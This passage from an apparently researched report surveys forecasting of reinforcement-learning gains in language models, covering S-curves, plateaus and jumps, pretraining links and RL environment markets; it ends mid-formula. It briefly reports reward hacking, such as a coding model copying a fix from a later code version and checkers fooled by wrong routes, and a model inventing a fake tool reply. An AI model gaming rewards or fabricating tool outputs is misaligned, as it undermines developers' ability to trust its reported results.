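Some recipes never reach a ceiling because training breaks down. The researchers' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. The usual warning was a growing share of attempts cut off by the length limit. Once that share reached 10 to 15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. The S-curve can only rise, so it could not have predicted the fall with any parameters. With ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. The forecasts therefore depended on first finding a stable recipe, which took many compute-intensive experiments.

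Runs by other developers are often much less orderly. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 public training runs, including a test set of 150 RL runs from more than twenty code repositories. They tested how well each forecasting method could predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. The best curve-fitting program scored 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning but only 0.13 on RL.

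Language models did better, partly because they could also read a description of the experiment, its settings and parts of its code. The best scored 0.66 on loss curves and 0.43 on RL. Without the description and code, Claude Opus 5's RL score fell from 0.43 to 0.33, so the text accounted for about a third of its lead over the curve fitter. Like the finding about precision, this suggests that the recipe affects the later course of an RL run in ways that are not yet visible in the early curve.

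The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Khatri and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each of 1,000 fixed problems, whereas public logs mostly contain the noisy reward from whatever problems came up in training. They also used the first half of each run, by which point most of the gain was visible, while the other results used only the first fifth. For an outsider with a developer's training log, 0.13 to 0.43 is probably more realistic.

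Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasters could spot failures, using 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones from all types of training. Shortly before a failure, with 2% of the planned run to go, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four, which is too weak to be of much practical use. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures.

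### From practice problems to other tests

The S-curves describe performance on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so both sets had the same style and range of difficulty. Forecasters usually care about performance on a different test or in real work, so they need to know whether the curve also applies there.

Khatri and colleagues measured scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. In the two largest runs, AIME scores rose steadily with RL compute, and changes that raised the ceiling on the held-out problems, such as a larger model and longer attempts, also tended to raise AIME scores. But runs with fewer problems per training step soon stopped improving on outside tests while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. A forecaster who correctly predicted the S-curve for those runs could still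 have wrongly expected AIME scores to keep rising. AIME is also fairly similar to the training problems, since both consist of maths questions with answers that a program can check, so transfer to law or office work would be a much harder test.

When the researchers trained on a mix of maths and programming problems, performance on each subject still followed its own S-curve, with a ceiling of 0.595 for maths and 0.615 for programming. The maths ceiling was within the margin of error of the 0.610 ceiling from maths-only training.

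RL on commercial-scale models also produces regular curves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on the training tasks rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This is true both for success on a single attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta describes the gains as "smooth, predictable", but it published the curves after the run, without an earlier forecast to compare them with. The smoothness makes a forecast possible, but the straight line must eventually flatten because the score can't exceed 100%, and Meta does not estimate when that will happen.

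### Predicting the result from the pretrained model

Fitting an S-curve requires data from the RL run itself, so a forecast made before RL begins must rely on a link between pretraining and the result of RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Shen, Li and colleagues, looked for such a link in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

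The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games. Each model then learned, by imitating synthetic examples, to write out several possible continuations before choosing its move. In the RL stage, it attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move matched the solution. The researchers ran this stage on 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

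Most of the runs ended well before the scores levelled off, so Shen and colleagues could not estimate their ceilings reliably. They used a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute instead, which approximates the middle of an S-curve:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, which the researchers set at $10^{20}$ operations. The function $g$ gives the extra score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

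When every model received the same RL treatment, with the same amount of compute, pretraining loss predicted the score very well. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of RL to −0.99 at $10^{20}$, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score.

According to the fitted function, the same reduction in loss raises the score more when the loss is already lower. Lowering the loss from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the score by about five percentage points, from 0.09 to 0.14, while lowering it from 0.55 to 0.50 adds about ten. The estimated floor for loss in this chess data is 0.41, so the pattern fits Pachocki's expectation of larger gains near the floor.

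Pretraining also affected how quickly the models improved during RL. The slope $g$ rose with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84 on the logarithmic scale), and model size had a smaller effect. In the fits, ten times as many tokens added a little under two percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Better pretrained models therefore started higher and improved faster, at least on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, strong models started close to the maximum score and could gain little.

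Shen and colleagues gave all their models the same RL recipe and compared them at equal RL compute. Their findings therefore don't conflict with the results of OpenAI's models, where o3 scored far above GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss, because o3 went through large-scale RL for reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not. Loss can rank models that receive the same RL, but comparing other models also requires knowing how much RL each one received.

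The researchers tested the formula by predicting each run from the other 35. The typical error was about one percentage point when they used the run's measured loss, and about two when they also had to predict the loss from model size and tokens. They then predicted all the runs of each size from the runs of the other sizes. The error was still below two points for the three smaller sizes, but it was almost five for the 680-million-parameter models. This last test is the most relevant to forecasting, because developers want to predict a large model from smaller ones. The 680-million-parameter models had only about three times as many parameters as the next size down.

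Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to estimate their ceilings. Estimating them for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower loss. This suggests that the ceiling probably depends on pretraining too, but the evidence comes from ten runs of a very small model.

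Average performance can be predictable even when changes on individual puzzles are less so. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often raised the probability of a wrong move. This helps explain why success on a single attempt rose steadily while success in 16 attempts barely improved for the larger models. A good forecast of the overall score may therefore be of little help in predicting which hard problems a model will newly solve.

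Shen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds outside chess. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mainly on mathematical text, and saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each version with RL on maths problems. Again, versions with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to chess. But all 14 versions came from a single model, so the test does not show how the relationship changes with model size, and that model is much smaller than current commercial ones.

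### Agent tasks

Much current RL trains agents, which take many steps with tools before a program scores the outcome. Khatri and colleagues left such tasks to future work. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a scaling law for dividing a compute budget among more environments, tasks and attempts in this kind of training.

The researchers fitted the law to models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, at one, two, four and eight times a base amount of compute. They then used it to choose the division for a 14-billion-parameter model at 32 times the base amount, and trained that model to test the choice. Its success rate on held-out tasks was 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points higher than with other divisions, including one adapted from a well-known rule for pretraining. Matching that success rate with the adapted rule would have taken about 1.4 times as much compute.

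The law also applied fairly well to other kinds of agent work. When the researchers re-estimated its exponents from software and web tasks, each changed by less than 0.04. On the software tasks, however, the exponents for environments and tasks were too close to tell apart, so a developer using the law would have little reason to favour one over the other.

These results are good evidence that a developer can use small runs to plan a larger one, even for agents, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the next generation of models. The agent study extrapolated to four times the largest compute in its fit, and the 100,000-GPU-hour forecast only doubled the compute. By contrast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and OpenAI presumably changed the recipe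 and the tasks as well. Predicting o3 from a curve fitted to o1's training would therefore have required a larger extrapolation than either RL forecast, and the curve's formula does not include changes to the recipe or tasks.

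## Why some abilities appear abruptly during reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues' smooth curves were averages over 1,000 maths problems of varied difficulty. On a single type of problem, reinforcement learning (RL) can produce almost no progress for hundreds of training steps, followed soon by near-perfect scores. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the flat part would conclude that the model would never learn. The main reason for the jump is that a model gets no information about how to succeed while all its attempts fail.

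### How a small change in the success rate can start learning

With an all-or-nothing reward, a group of 16 failed attempts teaches the model nothing. For a model that succeeds on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
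| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

A model with a success rate of 0.1% learns nothing from more than 98% of its groups of attempts. At 10%, it still fails most of the time but learns from four groups in five. Slightly better pretraining, a few worked examples or practice on related tasks can therefore be enough for learning to start, even if they hardly change the model's test score.

When the success rate $p$ is low, the share of useful groups is close to $16p$, so doubling the rate doubles the number of useful groups. Those groups raise the rate further, which produces more useful groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that each training step covers 48 problems with 16 attempts each, and every success multiplies the model's success rate on that type of problem by 1.01. Starting from 0.01%, the model needs about 1,300 steps to reach 1%, then only about 15 more to pass 50%. After 1,000 steps its success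 rate is still 0.04%, which most tests could not distinguish from zero. Starting from 0.02%, it would reach 1% in about half as many steps.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden on a chart, but here the all-or-nothing reward changes the training itself.

### Plateaus and jumps in experiments

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RL can teach a model something it never gets right. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved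 none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts.

Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress on 742 training puzzles, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Training succeeded when they used partial credit for a short period and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the test puzzles. The researchers call this grokking, a term for when a neural network suddenly begins to generalise after a long period without visible progress.

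Partial credit probably helped by getting the model to the point where it occasionally produced complete solutions by chance. At 768 attempts per step, the model made about 346,000 attempts during the plateau, so the all-or-nothing reward could reinforce even very rare successes.

The same treatment failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the model never produced a complete solution. For HAS, practice on some other puzzles could replace the partial credit. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training first on a family about matching patterns, but not after training first on one about reading colours as binary numbers. The two families were about equally hard for other models, so a developer who chose practice tasks by difficulty alone could easily have chosen the wrong one.

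The timing of the jump also depended on the training method. The jump came sooner when Sun and colleagues saved successful attempts and reused them in later groups. It came sooner still when they also showed the model which test cases it had failed, though this feedback made training less stable. Someone who knew only the model, the puzzles and the compute would have had trouble predicting the step at which the jump would occur.

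A second experiment produced a jump without any partial credit. The model had to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, and it could already solve a few of the easier problems. Its success rate on 6,000 training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to 70%. The ability carried over to some other tasks. The model solved 50 to 75% of slightly harder problems and 60 to 70% of some problems that combined two kinds of motion, but less than 10% of the hardest problems. It still scored close to zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path.

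Not all RL runs have plateaus like these. Whether a run has them may depend on how evenly its training tasks are spaced in difficulty, according to a theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The theory covers tasks that require a chain of correct steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes a 10-step task in 35% of attempts but an 80-step task in only 0.02%, so it can learn from the short task but almost never from the long one. If practice on short tasks raises its accuracy to 97% per step, it will complete the 80-step task about 9% of the time, and more than three-quarters of groups of attempts will contain a success.

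If a model trains on tasks of 10, 15, 20 steps and so on, it can start learning each length while it is still improving on the one before, so progress is steady. But when the training tasks skip from 10 steps to 80, the model's score on the 80-step tasks stays flat until it has become very accurate on the 10-step ones, then jumps. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer network and saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the training data skipped some lengths, performance on longer numbers stayed near zero for a long time before it jumped, and sometimes it never improved. A developer can therefore make progress more predictable by adding tasks of intermediate difficulty, but outsiders rarely know whether it has done so.

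### Does RL create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

When a model's success rate jumps during RL, the model may have had the ability all along and rarely used it. The best-known example is the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that during RL the model had begun to stop partway through a solution and rework it. Other researchers soon found that pretrained models sometimes did this before any RL. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution by the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B to a hard competition problem about how many residents of a town own certain items. The model got a negative number, wrote that there must be an error, tried twice more and reached the right answer.

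Yue and colleagues argue that the same is true of RL's gains in general. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt, the RL-trained models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 maths problems that the researchers kept out of training:

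| RL steps | Solved on a single attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's chance of success on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all shrank. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the solutions the RL-trained model wrote, which suggests it could have produced them itself.

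Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, and most of those problems had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a solution must pass a set of tests.

The evidence that original models catch up with RL-trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, models trained with each of the six RL methods compared scored slightly above the original model at 256 attempts. The RL runs were also short by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

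Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reply in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that these tests used problems the original models could often solve already, so there was little need for RL to teach anything new. They designed a task on which the original model would fail. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that alter text, for example by removing vowels, and that have meaningless names such as "func_16". The model first learned each function by imitating correct solutions. In the RL stage, it had to apply one function to the result of another without seeing the definitions. The researchers then tested it on functions left out of the RL stage.

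After RL on these two-function problems, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions left both scores near zero. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to two-function problems never raised accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%.

On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the models with and without this RL shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On five-function problems, unlike in the table above, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark mixing easy and hard problems can hide a new ability, because the easy problems dominate the average.

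Later experiments mostly support the idea that RL can teach models to combine skills, but they disagree about what the model must know first. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths problems, had seemed to show that RL could not teach this. Models trained on separate skills often scored above 69% on those skills but usually failed when a problem needed two at once. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports that explanation with more ordinary maths problems. After RL on pairs of linked problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

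*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter requirement. Its models could solve each part of a problem, but RL taught them to solve chains of three to five parts only if they had already seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the models did not improve with RL. Llama needed no examples in the string experiment, perhaps because it had seen plenty of similar combinations in pretraining.

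In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on data they generated, to rule out this kind of hidden experience. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". In the RL stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. If it applied one rule at a time, it would run out of tokens on the hard problems. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

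The model had learned to merge several rules into one step, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500. They appeared only if the pretraining data contained enough shortening steps in a row. RL was much less successful when Abdulsalam and colleagues included a similar share of shortening steps but scattered them among other steps. The result also held for Qwen3-4B on a logic task with four levels of difficulty and 40 problems at each level. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems, from the easiest level to the hardest, with 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of them even with 1,024 attempts.

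This is good evidence that RL can build a procedure that a model practically never used before. But the pretrained model failed partly because of the token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the same problems one rule at a time, which would have given testers some warning of the ability.

Both sides find that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and neither claims that RL can teach a skill from nothing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, RL can succeed only if the pretrained model already assigns enough probability to good answers. In the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened good moves on easy puzzles and sometimes uncovered rare ones on hard puzzles, which also fits both views. RL probably does more to sharpen existing skills on familiar problems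 and more to build new ones on long or unusual problems. The long or unusual problems matter more to a forecaster, because a model already shows some ability on familiar ones.

### Testing for an ability before it appears

If RL mainly makes abilities reliable, a developer can get an early warning by giving the pretrained model many attempts at each task. RL might soon make the model reliable at any task it solves once in several hundred attempts. The tester needs about $3/p$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, where $p$ is the success rate per attempt. That is 3,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.1% and 30,000 at 0.01%, which is practical when a program can check the answers but not when an expert has to read them.

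Such a test gives a rough upper limit rather than a forecast. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69% of the maths problems in the table within 256 attempts, but after 450 steps of RL it solved only 28% on a single attempt. The test also does not show how long the improvement will take.

If RL builds new abilities, sampling the pretrained model many times can miss them. In the rewriting experiment, 1,024 samples would have turned up no correct answers on the hardest problems. A more useful test would have checked whether the model could apply each rule alone and several in a row. A developer would also need to know whether the RL tasks reward combining the rules. The order in which combined skills appear may be partly predictable too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model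 mastered expressions that divide the work evenly between two parts before it mastered long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided forms remained difficult throughout.

Seeing no successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, nearly 5% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, which may well be enough for RL to start working.

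Light training can reveal abilities that repeated sampling misses. Before RL became a large part of training, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this idea to forecast what larger pretrained models would be able to do. They assumed that a model performs at chance level until its pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and then improves in a straight line:

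$$\text{score}=A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B.$$

Here $B$ is the chance-level score and $A$ is the rate of improvement. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task moved the threshold to a higher loss, so weaker models began to show the ability. The more examples the researchers used, the further it moved. They described the shift with a second formula,

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. By extending this curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could estimate the loss at which a model would show the ability without fine-tuning.

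The researchers fitted the formulas to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining, then checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four language and maths tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. The method could predict the threshold across a roughly fourfold increase in pretraining compute on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but across only about a twofold increase on the other two tests. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's programming results across a thousandfold increase in compute, but its small models could already solve the problems occasionally.

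Snell and colleagues also tested their method on a harder case, the APPS programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to test this. The forecast assumed that developers would prompt the larger model without training it further on such tasks. Once developers run extensive RL on programming, a much smaller model may gain the ability, so the method is now more useful for predicting what a model could learn than how large it must be.

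A more recent paper, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found in chess experiments that loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before RL. Models can therefore rank differently after RL than a test before RL would suggest. Forecasting results after RL from loss has worked for average scores, but nobody seems to have shown that it can predict when a particular ability will jump.

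The Manufactoria experiments suggest one practical test, which is to run a short RL trial with partial credit and count the complete solutions. On both HAS and PREPEND, the partial score rose and then stalled, so the training curves alone gave little reason to expect RL to succeed on HAS and fail on PREPEND. But the model occasionally solved a HAS puzzle completely and never solved a PREPEND puzzle. Detecting a success rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts, or around 40 training steps in a run the size of the one Sun and colleagues used. A developer could easily run that many attempts for the abilities that worry it most. Outsiders usually could not run the test on the leading closed models, because they would need access to the model before RL and some idea of the tasks the developer plans to train it on.

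## How the choice of training tasks decides which abilities improve

Pretraining text covers almost every subject, so a model that gets better at predicting it tends to get better at many things at once. RL mainly improves the kinds of work for which a developer has gathered tasks and written ways to check the results. Developers usually decide in private which abilities to work on and when, and public records of training compute don't show those decisions.

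The gains can be very uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, describes "targeted training for professional environments" and advances in computer use, which means operating software through the screen as a person would. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (composite of many tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
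| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

A forecaster who predicted the composite score exactly would have missed that the AutomationBench score more than doubled. OpenAI credits pretraining as well as RL, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole pattern. But better pretraining alone would probably raise the composite too.

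### What makes a domain trainable

RL needs a way to check the result, and this is harder to build for most work than for mathematics. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and found that the main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model may find the fix in a later version of the same code. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which presents a test of 108 long computer tasks, gives another example. If a task asks for the shortest walking route, a checker that tests only the waypoints will also accept a driving route. The test has an average of 27 checks per task. For work with no single right answer, such as making a slide deck, developers may pay consultants and designers to write a marking guide, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

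The model also has to succeed at a task sometimes to learn from it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success, while a group of 16 has only a 28% chance. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task and move on to harder ones. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30%, so that the tasks the model can't do at first become learnable as training goes on. This mix fits Huang and colleagues' theory about evenly spaced difficulty.

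Besides meeting both conditions, a task must be cheap to repeat thousands of times from the same starting point. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls domains with such tasks "grindable" and argues that this repeatability matters as much as being able to check the answer.

### Coding and computer use

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, tried to explain why computer use had progressed more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax form was submitted. For a coding task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature and let them work at once. But the developer cannot send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel also mentioned that pretraining includes much less high-quality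 visual data and that video quickly fills models' working memory.

Developers can get around this by copying the website. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for an ordinary replica, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that labs outsource much of this copying. Cheap copies can be useless, and one lab researcher complained that many vendors generate buggy websites with AI. *OSWorld 2.0* also uses 31 self-hosted web services, partly to avoid the blocks that real sites put on automated visitors.

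On short tasks, computer use appears to have improved much faster than Patel suggests. On the original OSWorld test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 14.9%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a corrected version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The tracker site gentic.news gives a human score of 72.4%. The corrections make the two model scores hard to compare exactly, but they cannot account for most of the 71-point rise.

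Patel's point holds up better on long tasks. The median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the short tasks, completed only 20.6% of these, although it earned 54.8% in partial credit. In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* reported that Alibaba's largest computer-use model completed 21.2%. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% in the table above is partial credit on a subset of the tasks, so it cannot be compared with these completion rates. It is clearly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7% on the same measure.

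Long attempts also take a lot of computation to repeat. The smaller Qwen-CUA model took an average of 219 steps and about 245,000 tokens per task, roughly 20 times the token limit that Khatri and colleagues set for a maths problem. Training on perfect copies of every website would still require this computation. The agents' typical mistakes on *OSWorld 2.0* also had little to do with websites. They operated the software well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. More website replicas will help with these mistakes only if the tasks inside them are long enough, and change enough along the way, to expose them.

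Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can write accurate copies of applications themselves. The September results are consistent with this, but OpenAI has not said how it built its environments. Its research vice president, Mia Glaese, told reporters that the company had come a long way from "aspirationally training for computer use" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had evidently chosen this target well before the ability became useful, and outsiders could not tell from the choice alone when the training would succeed.

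### The trade in RL environments

Developers build some environments themselves and buy others. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. The environment company Mechanize estimates that using a task in training costs about $2,400 in compute, so training on a poor task usually wastes more on compute than the task cost to buy. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. That sum is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

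Money is therefore probably not the main limit on how fast developers can add domains. The interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, but supervising them and checking their work was hard. A forecaster who knows only how much compute a lab has would miss this source of delay.

The suppliers' own figures are less useful because they mix environments with other products. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*), but that total covers all its work with human experts. Mercor then bought Deeptune, which specialises in RL environments, as Riley (2026) reported in July in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Scale AI said in February that over half its training work involves RL, but that figure covers only one vendor,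 which has an interest in the trend.

Scale AI also told Kantrowitz that models from different labs were diverging because some developers were concentrating on coding and others on office work or consumers. OpenAI's comparison gives this some support. On DeepSWE, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, within about a point of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, Gemini scored 19.1%, Sol 37.3% and Astra 57.9%. The models also differ in size and pretraining, so training tasks are only one possible cause. Still, a forecaster can't assume that labs with similar scores on one software test will gain the next ability at the same time.

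Developers have good reason to hide what they are training. Barber and Denain found that confidentiality was one motive for building environments in-house, and that buyers pay four or five times as much for an exclusive deal. But job advertisements, partnerships with software companies and vendors' hiring still give hints. One founder told Barber and Denain that office workflows were "going to explode this year". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 later listed gains in computer use and long office tasks as well as coding, and OpenAI reported its jump on AutomationBench in September. The founder had correctly predicted the area months ahead, but not the size or exact date of the gains.

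It may be easier to predict when other labs will catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, some of it RL environments, and reports that Chinese labs have bought the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought. An environment loses value as models improve, so a vendor that is free to resell one will want to resell it quickly.

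### How far training on one domain spreads

If practice in one domain improved all the others, the choice of tasks would matter much less. Cheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both on 48,000 maths problems, and trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding ones. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. The table gives some of their scores, in percent:

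| Test | Qwen before RL | Qwen, maths only | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before RL | Gemma, maths only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
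| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Maths training affected other abilities, but whether they improved or got worse depended on the model. Of 14 tests outside maths, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models trained on identical problems, yet their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the tests. Qwen improved at planning, for example, but Gemma did not, so a forecast for Gemma based on Qwen's result would have been wrong.

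The coding problems made up less than a tenth of the mixed training set, yet they unexpectedly raised the AIME 2024 score by 13 points over maths-only training, while raising the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by only 1.4. Scores on the other two hard maths tests also rose, so luck on the 30 AIME problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the losses involve habits more than knowledge. In one tool-use example, Qwen made the correct call both before and after RL, but after RL it then generated a fake tool reply and repeated the call, so it failed the task. A developer could probably correct this with a little more training.

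Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL changes which strategies it prefers. In their simplified model, the probability of strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ after training satisfies

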